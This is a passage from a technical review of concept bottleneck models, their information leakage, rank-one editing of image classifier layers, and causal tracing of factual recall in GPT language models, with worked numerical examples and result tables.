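Leakage can also make up for a missing concept. Mahinpei and colleagues generated points with three independent coordinates and asked whether at least two were positive. The concepts were the signs of the first two coordinates. These signs determine the answer when they agree, but the answer depends on the third when they differ, so accuracy from the two signs alone cannot exceed 75 per cent. A joint bottleneck with only these two concepts exceeded 90 per cent. Each of its neurons predicted its own concept almost perfectly (an AUC of at least 0.97)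 and also predicted the missing one with an AUC of about 0.75. Adding a spare, unlabelled neuron did not solve the problem, because it did not reliably learn the missing concept and the labelled neurons still carried information about that concept.

### Where the concept predictors look

Margeloiu and colleagues also used attribution maps to see which parts of a bird photograph influenced each concept score. The maps for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird, and those for "leg colour" missed the legs with all three attribution methods. The independent bottleneck did no better than the joint one here, although its concept predictor had never been trained on species labels.

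*Towards a Deeper Understanding of Concept Bottleneck Models Through End-to-End Explanation* (2023), which used a different attribution method, similarly found that models could make a prediction about a body part without seeing it. The bird's eye often received high attribution regardless of the concept.

Margeloiu and colleagues caution that existing attribution methods may be poorly suited to concept layers. Another possible explanation is that the bird labels are the same for every photograph of a species, so a network can learn to predict leg colour by recognising the species from its head. That is a sensible way to fit such labels, but the concept score is then partly a prediction of the species.

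### Effects on corrections and explanations

In the two-species example, suppose an expert confirms that a bird of species A has red wings and replaces 0.91 with 1. The final layer now computes $100(1 - 0.94) = 6$ and gives species B a probability of 0.998. Although 1 is the right value, entering it erased the information that the model had been using and turned a correct prediction into a wrong one.

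Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, observed this kind of failure on the bird photographs and on hospital records. As they corrected more concepts, the joint models quickly became less accurate, and both joint and sequential models still made mistakes even with every concept corrected. Koh and colleagues found that corrections did help their joint bird model, perhaps because they entered typical high and low scores, which stay within the range the final layer was trained on.

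Leakage also makes the final layer's weights misleading. In the example, they suggest that red wings distinguish B from A, which is false. When Mahinpei and colleagues inspected their leaky models, the sign of one coordinate appeared more important than it was. Margeloiu and colleagues compared the importance of each concept in their bird models with its importance in a model given the true concepts. The two measures agreed only moderately for the sequential bottleneck ($R^2 = 0.47$, where 1 is perfect agreement) and less for the joint one (0.24).

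### Binary concepts and the correlations between them

The obvious remedy is to pass only yes/no values to the final layer. In the binary model of Havasi and colleagues, the label predictor trains on true concept values. To classify a new image, the model samples 200 lists of yes/no values from the predicted probabilities, predicts a label from each list and averages the results. In the two-species example, the label predictor would receive "yes" for both species during training, so it could not learn to distinguish 0.91 from 0.97.

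*Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) tested binary values on artificial data whose concepts were uninformative by design. A model that used probabilities classified the data accurately, but accuracy fell to about 50 per cent with binary values, as it should when concepts are uninformative. Binary values do not remove all unintended information, though. Mahinpei and colleagues still reached 78 per cent accuracy with 100 meaningless yes/no concepts.

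Binary values usually cost accuracy. Some of the loss comes from predicting each concept separately. Suppose a model is unsure whether an animal has fur or scales and gives each a probability of 0.5. If it draws the two values independently, a quarter of the lists will contain both and another quarter neither. Havasi and colleagues avoid this with an autoregressive predictor, which predicts each concept from the image and the concepts already drawn:

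$$p(c \mid x) = \prod_{k=1}^{K} p(c_k \mid x, c_1, \dots, c_{k-1}).$$

Once the model has sampled "fur", it can give "scales" a probability near zero. Correcting one concept then also changes the predictions for related ones, as in the Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models of the previous section.

The table gives percentages on test data. A prediction counts as correct in the concept columns only if every concept is right. The hospital task uses concepts such as "severe fever" to predict a score that warns doctors of a patient's decline.

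| Model | Birds: concepts | Birds: species | Hospital: concepts | Hospital: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilities, independent training | 48.1 | 72.8 | 38.7 | 45.9 |
| Probabilities, joint training, $\lambda = 1$ | 47.7 | 75.4 | 38.7 | 48.0 |
| Probabilities, joint training, $\lambda = 0.01$ | 0.1 | 82.1 | 32.1 | 47.9 |
| Binary | 68.0 | 79.5 | 38.7 | 46.6 |
| Binary, autoregressive | 81.4 | 81.7 | 41.0 | 48.5 |

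With $\lambda = 0.01$, the joint model predicted the right species for 82 per cent of the birds but got every concept right for only one in a thousand. The autoregressive model was almost as accurate on species and usually predicted the right concepts too. It also responded best to corrections.

The bird comparison makes the binary models look somewhat better than they are. The independent model got 48 per cent of the concept lists right and the plain binary model got 68 per cent, but leakage cannot explain the gap because both models train their concept predictors on the same objective. The binary model trained for 150 passes through the data and used a small network as its label predictor, while the independent model trained for 60 passes and used a linear one. On the hospital records, where both kinds of model trained for 20 passes, their concept accuracy was identical and the autoregressive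 gain was about 2 points.

That gain also requires much more training time. Based on the reported timings, the autoregressive model took about five times as long to train on birds as the models that use probabilities, and about seven times as long on hospital records.

### Side channels and concept embeddings

Better concept predictions don't help when the concept list lacks information the task needs. To handle this case, Havasi and colleagues add a side channel, a set of binary values that the model learns without labels and passes to the label predictor with the named concepts. When they trained on only part of the concept list, the side channel raised accuracy to that of the leaky joint model.

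They also train a small network to guess the side channel's values from the named concepts. Using these guesses instead of the real values switches the side channel off, so a user can choose between a more accurate prediction and one that the named concepts fully explain. Comparing the two gives a completeness score,

$$C = \frac{I(y; c)}{I(y; c, x)},$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. In the task with three coordinates, the label is worth one bit. The two named signs settle it half the time and reveal nothing otherwise, so they provide half a bit, and $C = 0.5$ if the input determines the label.

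Havasi and colleagues found that correcting concepts still worked in models with a side channel, which Koh and colleagues had worried might carry the label and make corrections useless. In bird classification, correcting one or two groups of concepts helped less than it did in a model with the full list of concepts, but the difference soon disappeared with further corrections.

A concept embedding model represents each concept with a vector instead of a single number. It computes two vectors from the image for each concept, one for presence and one for absence, and mixes them according to the concept's predicted probability. When a person corrects a concept, the model uses just one of the two vectors, which still contains other information about the image, so the correction loses less information than overwriting a single number would. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*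 argues that these vectors tend to amplify leakage and can make the model harder to interpret than an ordinary bottleneck.

Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, argues that eliminating leakage is the wrong goal. Concept lists are nearly always incomplete, and a model without the concept "scales" will struggle to recognise reptiles unless the information arrives some other way. Leakage is benign, on this view, if it supplies what the list lacks and is stored separately from the part of the representation that a correction changes. To encourage this, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a loss

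$$L_{\text{int}} = \mathbb{E}\big[L_Y\big(f(g(x \mid C := c)),\, y\big)\big],$$

where $g(x \mid C := c)$ is the concept layer's output after someone has corrected every concept. Imagine that the two-species model has a spare neuron. After correction, "red wing" is 1 for both species, so the model can reduce this loss only by using the spare neuron to tell them apart. It then no longer needs to hide the difference in the red-wing score.

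The main test used 22 of the bird concepts and a layer with 500 additional unlabelled neurons. Correcting concepts in this model hardly helped without the new loss, but worked when the loss was given a strong weight. Before any correction, the model trained with the strong weight named 73.3 per cent of species correctly, compared with 47.6 per cent for an independent bottleneck with the same 22 concepts. The two models predicted the concepts about equally well, with AUCs of 0.937 and 0.939.

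Espinosa Zarlenga then compared the five largest weights for each species in the two final layers. On average, 4.3 of the five matched, compared with 4.5 for two independent bottlenecks trained from different random starts and 2.0 for the leaky model without the new loss. This is good evidence that the leaky model uses the named concepts in much the same way, but it doesn't establish that those concepts explain most predictions. Hundreds of smaller weights on unlabelled neurons can have a large combined effect, and the 26 points of extra accuracy must have come from something other than the 22 concepts.

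Unlabelled neurons are a serious limitation for someone trying to remove a shortcut. They can encode the background of a photograph as easily as a missing concept, and they have no named value to inspect or correct. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that shortcuts are a legitimate concern but considers them a problem for neural networks in general.

The argument extends to language models, which researchers often analyse with sparse autoencoders. These networks re-express an activation as a combination of a few features from a large set. Changing one feature while leaving the rest of the activation intact can alter a model's behaviour in a targeted way, and Espinosa Zarlenga counts this as using benign leakage. These researchers assume that activations carry much more information than any named feature, and they try to find where a concept is stored rather than remove everything else.

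### Measuring leakage

Leakage is easy to miss because it doesn't make label predictions less accurate. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives the example of a model that recognises men by storing the name of a basketball team in the concept "young". The paper proposes the LEAK score, which measures how much better the learned concepts predict the label than the true concepts do. This gap is measured first for the concepts least correlated with the label, then again as the others are added in order of correlation. The score is the average of the gaps, with negative gaps counted as zero.

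Other measures use mutual information. Concept-task leakage is how much more information a predicted concept gives about the label than the concept's true value does. In the two-species example, the score gives one bit of information about the label, while the true value gives none. Interconcept leakage is the same comparison for pairs of concepts. Skirzyński and colleagues calculated both measures for four kinds of model, each trained once.

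| Model | Concept-task leakage | Interconcept leakage |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bottleneck | 0.052 | 0.012 |
| Concept embeddings | 0.098 | 0.024 |
| Probabilistic embeddings | 0.108 | 0.041 |
| Energy-based model | 0.002 | 0.000 |

The embedding models leaked about twice as much as the ordinary bottleneck, which supports the objection to them, although the evidence is weak because each model was run only once. The energy-based model scored almost no leakage, but Skirzyński and colleagues explain that it bypasses its concepts and predicts the label directly from the image. A low leakage score is therefore reassuring only if the label depends on the concept layer.

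The estimates can be unstable because measuring mutual information usually requires training another model to predict the label or concept, and the result depends on how good that model is. In *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025) found that the choice of classifier affected the stability of their measure. They validated it mainly on synthetic data, where they could control how much information leaked, and left real datasets to future work.

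### Converting and repairing a trained model

All these models need training with a concept layer in place. Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022), in *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, instead add one to a finished network. For each concept, they collect 50 pairs of images with and without it and fit a linear classifier to the network's activations. The vector $v_i$ perpendicular to the classifier's boundary is the direction for concept $i$. An image with activation $h$ then gets the concept score

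$$s_i = \frac{h \cdot v_i}{\lVert v_i \rVert^2},$$

and a linear model with few nonzero weights predicts the label from these scores. The concept images can come from a different dataset, so nobody has to label the original training data. For everyday concepts, even these images are unnecessary. CLIP, a network trained on captioned photographs, places text and images in the same activation space, so its activation for the word "stripes" can serve as the direction.

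When the concepts are insufficient, Yuksekgonul and colleagues freeze the concept model and train a linear correction, called a residual, on the full activation. The table shows accuracy for the first three tasks and AUC for the skin lesions.

| Task | Original network | Concepts only | Concepts and residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 kinds of object) | 0.888 | 0.777 | 0.871 |
| CIFAR-100 (100 kinds of object) | 0.701 | 0.520 | 0.680 |
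| Bird species | 0.612 | 0.588 | 0.610 |
| Skin lesions, HAM10000 collection | 0.963 | 0.947 | 0.962 |
| Skin lesions, ISIC collection | 0.821 | 0.736 | 0.801 |

The concept-only models lost 11 points on CIFAR-10 and more than 8 on the ISIC lesions, so Yuksekgonul and colleagues are generous in describing them as comparable to the originals everywhere except on CIFAR-100. Concepts from CLIP reduced the drop on CIFAR-10 to 5.5 points, but CLIP is less reliable for specialised medical concepts. The residual recovers most of the accuracy because it is a side channel with access to everything in the activation. The concept scores can also leak information, because they are real numbers.

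Users can also repair the model by editing a weight in the final layer, which changes every prediction that depends on that weight, whereas a concept intervention changes only one prediction. Suppose a cat appears in every training photograph of a keyboard. The converted model might compute its "keyboard" score as $2 \times \text{keys} + 1.5 \times \text{cat}$, so a cat on a sofa scores 1.5. A user who sees the weight on "cat" can set it to zero, after which a cat on a sofa scores 0 and a keyboard alone still scores 2.

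Yuksekgonul and colleagues tested such edits with users and report significant performance gains without retraining or data from the new setting. According to a summary by appliedAI, a German AI organisation, the test images broke associations such as that between keyboards and cats, and editing improved average performance for all 30 participants.

Leakage can prevent an edit from fully removing a shortcut. Setting the weight on "cat" to zero does not change the residual, which can still detect the cat in the full activation. The direction for "fur" may also overlap with the one for "cat", so that a cat still raises the keyboard score through any weight on "fur". The user would have to test the edited model on photographs of cats without keyboards to see whether the shortcut remains.

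## Rewriting one layer of an image classifier

In a converted model like the one at the end of the previous section, a user can set the weight on "cat" to zero because the weight has that name. An ordinary classifier has no named weights, so the user has to indicate a concept some other way. Santurkar and colleagues introduced an edit in which the user does this with an altered image and a mask. If the edit works as intended, one altered picture of a police van will also help the classifier recognise fire engines and school buses on snow.

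The method comes from research on image generators. *Rewriting a Deep Generative Model* (Bau, Liu and colleagues, 2020) used it to change what a generator draws. In one example, a user pasted a hat onto one horse and pointed out the heads of four others, and the edited generator then put hats on horses in many poses and settings.

### A layer as a memory

A convolutional layer receives a grid of activation vectors, one for each location in the image. Bau and colleagues call each vector a key. The layer multiplies the key $k$ by its weight matrix $W$ to get a value $v = Wk$, which determines a small patch of the layer's output. The weights therefore act as a memory that links keys to values. In the generators that Bau and colleagues studied, the same key matched similar things in many images. If the weights linked the key for a dome to the value for a tree, the generator should draw a tree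 wherever it would have drawn a dome.

Such a memory is perfect when the keys $k_i$ have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another. The matrix $W = \sum_i v_i k_i^\top$ then returns exactly $v_j$ for the key $k_j$, because every other term contains a product $k_i^\top k_j$ that equals zero. But a 512-dimensional space has room for only 512 perpendicular keys, and a trained layer handles far more. Its keys can't all be perpendicular, so changing the value for one also changes the values for others.

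### Changing one entry

Suppose that a key $k^*$ should produce a new value $v^*$. Many matrices $W'$ would do this. Bau and colleagues want the one that disturbs the layer's existing outputs least:

$$\min_{W'} \sum_i \lVert W'k_i - Wk_i \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad W'k^* = v^*.$$

At the minimum, the change in the weights must satisfy

$$(W' - W)\,C = \Lambda\, k^{*\top}, \qquad C = \sum_i k_i k_i^\top,$$

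where $\Lambda$ is a vector with one number for each output. The matrix $C$ records how strongly the existing keys use each direction in activation space. Multiplying both sides by its inverse gives

$$W' = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k^*)^\top, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v^* - Wk^*}{k^{*\top}C^{-1}k^*}.$$

The added matrix has rank one, so all its rows are multiples of the same vector, $C^{-1}k^*$, which is the direction of the edit. A key perpendicular to that vector keeps its old value exactly. The wanted value $v^*$ affects only $\Lambda$.

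A layer with two inputs and two outputs shows why $C$ matters. Let $W$ be the identity matrix, so every value equals its key. The key $(1, 0)$ has occurred four times and $(0, 1)$ once, so $C$ is the diagonal matrix with entries 4 and 1. The user wants the key $(1, 1)$ to produce $(1, 3)$.

Here $C^{-1}k^* = (0.25, 1)$, and its product with $k^*$ is 1.25. The output falls short of the wanted value by $(0, 2)$, so $\Lambda = (0, 1.6)$ and

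$$W' = \begin{pmatrix}1 & 0\\ 0 & 1\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}0\\ 1.6\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0.25 & 1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1 & 0\\ 0.4 & 2.6\end{pmatrix}.$$

An edit that ignored $C$ would use the key itself as the direction. The resulting matrix, with rows $(1, 0)$ and $(1, 2)$, would also send $(1, 1)$ to $(1, 3)$.

| Key | Value before | After the edit with $C$ | After the edit without $C$ |
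|---|---|---|---|
| $(1, 1)$, the edited key | $(1, 1)$ | $(1, 3)$ | $(1, 3)$ |
| $(1, 0)$, seen four times | $(1, 0)$ | $(1, 0.4)$ | $(1, 1)$ |
| $(0, 1)$, seen once | $(0, 1)$ | $(0, 2.6)$ | $(0, 2)$ |

With $C$, the common key's output changes by 0.4 instead of 1, and the rare key's by 1.6 instead of 1, but the squared changes over all five earlier keys add up to 3.2 instead of 5. This trade-off is worthwhile only if common keys matter more than rare ones. $C$ measures how much the layer uses a direction, but not how serious a mistake in that direction would be.

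Real layers also contain nonlinear steps, so the formula for $\Lambda$ no longer holds. Bau and colleagues keep the direction from the linear case and search for $\Lambda$ by gradient descent.

### Results in image generators

Bau and colleagues tested the effect of the restriction by comparing their method with two less restricted ones. They edited StyleGANv2, which generates realistic images, to replace church domes with spires and, in a separate edit, to make faces smile. The table shows how well each edit succeeded and how much it changed the rest of the image, measured by perceptual difference, where 0 means no change.

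| Method | Dome area changed (%) | Change outside domes | Smiling faces (%) | Change outside mouths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | – | – | 78.4 | – |
| Restricted edit of one layer | 92.0 | 0.02 | 84.4 | 0.04 |
| Unrestricted edit of the same layer | 80.7 | 0.29 | 90.9 | 0.30 |
| Fine-tuning all weights | 41.2 | 0.36 | 85.8 | 0.40 |

The unrestricted edit produced more smiles than the restricted one, but it changed the rest of the face much more. On churches, the restricted edit was better at making the intended change and altered the rest of the image less.

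An edit can also generalise beyond the example that defines it. The church generator had learned from stock photographs to draw watermarks, and 1,000 of its images contained 64 watermarks in the middle and 26 at the bottom. Switching off the 30 neurons most associated with the text left six at the bottom. Bau and colleagues then chose one image that had lost its watermark this way and used it as the target for a rank-one edit. The edited generator drew no visible watermarks in 1,000 images.

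### From generators to classifiers

In a classifier, the goal is to change how the network reads an image rather than what it draws. Santurkar and colleagues illustrate this with a car whose ordinary wheels become wooden ones in the altered copy. They pass the altered image through the network up to the chosen layer and take the activations entering that layer as keys. They pass the original image through the same layer and take the activations leaving it as values. The mask, shrunk to the size of the layer's grid, selects the locations $S$ that contain the wheels. The edit then solves

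$$\min_\Lambda \sum_{(i,j)\in S} \big\lVert v^*_{ij} - f(k^*_{ij}; W') \big\rVert \quad \text{subject to} \quad W' = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}d)^\top,$$

where $f$ is the layer including its nonlinear steps. A wheel covers several locations and so supplies several keys, and $d$ is the main direction they share (the top eigenvector). With only one key, $d$ points the same way as the key, and the update takes the same form as before.

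This calculation doesn't use the label "car". The edit should make a wooden wheel produce the same activations as an ordinary wheel, so the later layers should respond as they would to an ordinary wheel. If the edit works, it should also help the model classify scooters and trucks with wooden wheels.

### Tests with a single example

The snow test used VGG16, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Santurkar and colleagues took one picture of a police van and replaced the road with a snow texture. They tested on real photographs of seven other classes, such as fire trucks and school buses, on snowy roads, with around 20 pictures for most classes. Editing one layer using the altered picture reduced errors across several classes, while fine-tuning on the same picture did not.

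An edit that makes snow look like road to the network could make it worse at recognising things that belong on snow, such as skis. An automatic segmentation model detected snow in 246 ImageNet test images. Accuracy on these fell from 92.27 to 91.05 per cent after the edit, a net loss of three images. This is reassuring, but these images were easier than average for the network, whose accuracy on ImageNet as a whole was 73.7 per cent. A small change to the weights is less likely to alter a confident prediction than an uncertain one.

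The other test concerned a shortcut in CLIP, the network trained on captioned photographs. A piece of paper with "iPod" written on it can make CLIP label almost any object an iPod. Santurkar and colleagues photographed six household objects, including a mug and a wine bottle, each with no paper, with blank paper and with the "iPod" label. CLIP recognised the objects with blank paper, so the writing caused the errors. They then edited the model to treat the text "iPod" as a blank area, using either a photograph of a teapot with the "iPod" label or a picture of a can opener with the typed word pasted on.

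Both versions of the edit corrected every error. Fine-tuning only one layer corrected some of them. Fine-tuning that layer and all later ones corrected most, but the model then associated the word "iPod" with teapots, the class in the training example, and became worse at recognising real iPods. The edit did not substantially reduce accuracy on ordinary images. The test used six objects and one word, so it shows that a single example can remove this shortcut, but not how often such a repair would work.

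### A larger test with altered images

To test more cases, Santurkar and colleagues built altered images automatically. A segmentation model found a concept, such as a road or a wheel, in photographs, and another program gave it a new texture, such as snow, wood or graffiti. They excluded cases where the concept was the object being classified, because a classifier shouldn't be expected to recognise a poodle after the whole dog has changed. They tested four networks, two trained on ImageNet and two on Places, a collection of scene photographs.

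Each edit used three or ten pairs of images from one randomly chosen class. Its score was the percentage of errors it corrected, counting only images that the network had classified correctly before the images were altered. For example, if wooden wheels cause 50 new errors, an edit that leaves 40 scores 20 per cent, and one that leaves 60 scores −20 per cent.

Editing and fine-tuning both corrected errors in the class that supplied the examples. In other classes, editing often corrected more than 20 per cent of the errors, even with only three pairs and with textures that differed from those in the examples. Fine-tuning typically caused more errors than it corrected in these classes, and adding examples often made the results worse. The gains from editing are impressive for so little data, but correcting just over 20 per cent of the errors still leaves most of them.

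Fine-tuning probably failed because its loss contains the altered images and their labels, but not the originals. If every picture with wooden wheels has the label "car", the network can lower the loss by learning a new shortcut, treating wooden wheels as a sign of a car. The teapot result fits this explanation. Editing uses the original images and no labels, so it is unclear from the comparison whether editing did better because of its different target or its restricted update.

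### Which part of the edit matters

Santurkar and colleagues distinguished between these possibilities by keeping the target and removing the rank-one restriction. The edit became much less effective, both in the class that supplied the examples and in other classes. Matching the original activations is therefore not enough, and they suggest that the restriction keeps the layer from overfitting to a handful of images.

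The restriction limits the update to rank one and uses $C$ and the keys to choose its direction. *Edit at your own risk* (Brown, Godfrey and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method that keeps only the rank limit. This method falls between fine-tuning and the full edit, as the table shows.

| Method | Target | Permitted change |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Class label | Any change to one or more layers |
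| Matching activations | Activations of the original image | Any change to one layer |
| Direct low-rank editing | Activations of the original image | A low-rank change in any direction |
| Rewriting | Activations of the original image | A low-rank change in directions set by $C$ and the keys |

Brown and colleagues conclude that much of rewriting's effectiveness comes from limiting the edit's rank alone. If so, the theory of keys and values may explain less of that effectiveness than the derivation suggests. But direct low-rank editing did poorly on altered images with added blur, noise and other corruption, so the choice of direction may still help.

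Their experiment also doesn't test the most interesting result of the original study, that an edit made with examples from one class, such as police vans, can generalise to another, such as school buses. The examples for each edit came from every class in the test, so no edit had to generalise to a new class. Brown and colleagues note that they don't know whether direct low-rank editing would do this as rewriting does. Their version of rewriting also differed slightly from the original, because their code subtracted the average key before computing $C$.

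### Does the edit find where the concept is?

Santurkar and colleagues tried editing several late layers and kept the one that corrected the most errors on validation images, subject to a limit of 0.25 per cent on the loss of overall accuracy. This finds a layer where the edit works well, but that need not be the layer that caused the mistake, because an edit to a late layer might compensate for a fault that arose earlier. Their selection method therefore gives little support to the idea that they localised the mistake, although the language of keys and values suggests this by making the edit appear to look up the entry for snow and overwrite it.

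Choosing the layer this way also takes more data than the edit itself. To find settings that generalised, the method relied on validation images that included altered pictures from many classes. For the snow and "iPod" tests, Santurkar and colleagues reused settings that had worked well in the larger test, which avoided tuning to such small test sets.

The mask provides a more direct check of whether the edit rewrites the entry for the concept. If it does, using only the locations that contain the concept should work best. Santurkar and colleagues found that using every location in the image worked better, and they left the mask out of the edits for both single-example tests. They attribute this to the additional locations limiting what else the edit changes. For example, a tree beside the road looks the same in both images, so including it trains the layer to keep its output for trees unchanged.

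That is plausible, but it weakens the claim that the edit targets a concept. The formula makes $d$ the main direction among all the keys in $S$. If $S$ covers the whole image, this direction may reflect whatever fills most of the picture rather than the snow. The edit still depends on the concept through the target values, since only the altered region needs a large change.

Later studies confirm that the best layer varies. Brown and colleagues fine-tuned single layers of CLIP. Early layers worked better than late ones for reading house numbers, but some late layers did best at estimating distances in street scenes. In *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors*, Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) also got very different results from rank-one edits to different layers of one network.

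Yang, Akhtar and colleagues propose using an attribution method to choose which layer to edit. The user supplies a corrupted image, for example one with a patch that the model has learned to use as a shortcut, and a clean copy. The method gradually changes the corrupted image into the clean one and adds up the gradients of the output with respect to each layer's activations along the way. It combines this attribution with the update direction $C^{-1}k^*$ to estimate how much editing each layer would reduce the error, then edits the layer with the highest score. They report repairing both shortcuts and hidden triggers that an attacker had planted in the training data, with as few as one clean image. However, the score is an approximation for small changes, so it may be less accurate for a full edit.

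A control that edits randomly chosen weights is a better test of localisation. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2024) included one in *Learning Where to Edit Vision Transformers*. A vision transformer divides an image into patches and repeatedly combines information from all of them. To correct one misclassified photograph, a second network chooses a small set of the transformer's weights for that photograph, and the researchers fine-tune only those. They train the second network on pictures with a piece of another image pasted on. It learns to select weights that can be adjusted to make the transformer treat the altered picture like the original.

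Yang, Huang and colleagues compared these selections with random ones of the same size. The learned selection was clearly better when the edit covered less than 1.65 per cent of the model's weights. The selections also overlapped more for photographs with the same kind of mistake than for photographs with different kinds. These results are evidence that the choice of weights matters, although mainly for very small edits. They cover only the choice within three of the transformer's twelve blocks, which the researchers had picked by trying out edits, much as Santurkar and colleagues picked a layer.

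Another approach measures what each part of the network contributes before changing anything. Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024), in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, switch off random groups of components, such as the filters of a convolutional network, and record the effect on a prediction. They then fit a linear model,

$$\text{predicted margin} = b + \sum_{i\ \text{still on}} w_i,$$

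where the margin is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. Suppose that, for a mug with an "iPod" label, $b = 0$, one filter has the weight −3 and another has 2. With both filters on, the margin is −1 and the classifier is wrong. Switching off the first filter should raise the margin to 2 and correct the mistake.

Shah and colleagues checked these predictions on groups of components that the linear model had not seen. The predictions correlated well with the true effects, and better than those from four other methods, including one that switches off a single component at a time. They then used the weights to choose which components to switch off, without any further training. They tested this on several tasks, including correcting individual errors, making a classifier "forget" a class and defending CLIP against misleading text. The measurements take a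 lot of computation. For a network with 22,720 filters, they recorded the effect of switching off 100,000 random combinations. Switching off a filter also puts the network in a state it never encountered in training, so the weights describe the effect of switching the filter off rather than its normal role.

These methods also differ in what the user must know. Yang, Huang and colleagues object that rewriting requires the user to know the new concept, its location and the concept it should resemble. Their own method needs only a misclassified image and the correct label. *Exploring and Leveraging Class Vectors for Classifier Editing* (2025) raises a related objection to masks and to edits that handle one image at a time, and proposes replacing the rule for an entire class instead. That could suit a user who wants to change how a model recognises one kind of object, but it seems less suited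 to snow, which affects many classes at once.

### Effects on the rest of the model

An edit that corrects its target may still damage other predictions, particularly on unusual images. Brown and colleagues edited VGG16 and a vision transformer using 136 combinations of concept and texture, then tested the edited models on corrupted images. The edited VGG16 models were less accurate than the original on corrupted ImageNet photographs. At every level of corruption, rewriting did less damage than unrestricted matching of activations in the same layer.

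They also report that the edits themselves are fragile, because accuracy on the altered images fell when they added corruption. This is weaker evidence of harm, since any classifier tends to lose accuracy when images are blurred, and the measure compares the edited model with itself on clean images rather than with the unedited model. That is enough to rank the methods but not to show that editing caused the loss. The tests on corrupted ImageNet also had a small flaw, because the examples for the edits came from the same photographs, though an edit used only about 0.2 per cent of them on average.

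A user can soften an edit by applying only part of it. Brown and colleagues move the weights a fraction $\alpha$ of the way from the original to the edited version:

$$W_\alpha = (1-\alpha)W + \alpha W'.$$

In the example with two inputs, $\alpha = 0.5$ sends the key $(1, 1)$ to $(1, 2)$, halfway to the target value, and changes the common key's output by 0.2 instead of 0.4. In real networks, accuracy on the edited task generally rose with $\alpha$ while accuracy on ImageNet fell, so the user can choose $\alpha$ to balance the two.

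Yang, Huang and colleagues tested for side effects more strictly. They argue that most ordinary test images are too easy for the model to reveal side effects, so they collected 2,071 images on which the original model was nearly undecided. Most editing methods corrected almost every image they were meant to fix, but few also corrected similar images without changing predictions on the 2,071. A method that adapts the rank-one update for language models generalised poorly when they applied it to vision transformers. LoRA, which makes low-rank changes to other parts of the network, preserved unrelated predictions but also generalised poorly. Limiting rank may therefore protect a model's other predictions without making the correction spread to similar cases.

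The directions a layer already uses determine whether an edit has to disturb other predictions. Yang, Akhtar and colleagues argue that rank-one edits are riskier for new conditions, such as snow, than for shortcuts in the training data. They show that if a new concept produces a key outside the directions that $C$ covers, the update fails to separate it cleanly from the existing keys. This may rarely happen in practice, because a layer with 512 input channels needs only 512 independent keys to cover every direction, and Santurkar and colleagues computed $C$ from the entire test set. Yang, Akhtar and colleagues also worry that one example may represent a new condition poorly. This concern is more convincing, since Santurkar and colleagues found that more examples generally improved their edits.

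An unused direction can even be an advantage. Suppose the layer in the worked example had only received the key $(1, 0)$. Then $C$ would have no inverse, and the update formula would fail. But changing $W$ to the matrix with rows $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 3)$ would send $(1, 1)$ to $(1, 3)$ and leave the output for $(1, 0)$ unchanged.

In *X-Edit*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) apply this idea to vision transformers that classify medical images. They calculate the weight change directly, without gradient descent, and confine it to the null space, the directions that the activations to be preserved do not use. They report more successful corrections and less forgetting than other methods on six medical image datasets. Their mathematical guarantee protects the model's established representations, but it covers new patients only if their scans produce activations within the same directions. A scan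 from an unfamiliar machine might use a direction that the edit has changed.

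## Locating and editing facts in language models

Santurkar and colleagues chose which layer of an image classifier to edit by trying several. For language models, researchers have tried to choose the layer by first finding where the network recalls a fact. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced causal tracing for this purpose in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, and used it to decide where to apply the rank-one update described in the previous section. Their edits did very well on the tests of the time. But Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) compared the tracing and editing results fact by fact in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, and found that tracing was almost useless for choosing the layer.

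### Tracing one fact

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. Nearly all current models are transformers, in which every layer holds an activation vector for each token. Two modules add to this vector in each layer. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and a small network called an MLP (multilayer perceptron) processes each token separately. For token $i$ in layer $l$,

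$$h_i^{(l)} = h_i^{(l-1)} + a_i^{(l)} + m_i^{(l)},$$

where $h$ is the activation, $a$ the contribution from attention and $m$ the contribution from the MLP.

Given the words "The Space Needle is in downtown", a GPT model predicts "Seattle". To find out which activations matter for this answer, causal tracing runs the model three times:

- In the clean run, the model reads the sentence normally, and the software records every activation.
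- In the corrupted run, the software adds random noise to the vectors for "Space Needle" before the first layer. The model can no longer tell what the subject is, and the probability of "Seattle" falls.
- In the restored run, the noise stays, but the software resets one activation, at one token and one layer, to its clean value. The layers above then compute as usual.

The indirect effect of that activation is the gain in the probability of the right answer,

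$$\text{IE} = P_{\text{restored}}(\text{Seattle}) - P_{\text{corrupted}}(\text{Seattle}).$$

For a similar sentence about the Space Needle, Hase and colleagues report that noise lowered the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001 in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights. If restoring one activation raised the probability to 0.4, the indirect effect would be 0.399, or 43 per cent of the probability lost to the noise. Repeating the restored run for each token and layer shows where the answer can be recovered.

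Meng and colleagues averaged such maps over 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion weights. Noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single activation in layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. Activations in the last layers at the end of the sentence also had a strong effect, as expected, because the model is about to produce the answer there. The effect in the middle layers was surprising, and it came mainly from the MLPs. Restoring their contributions at the last subject token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention.

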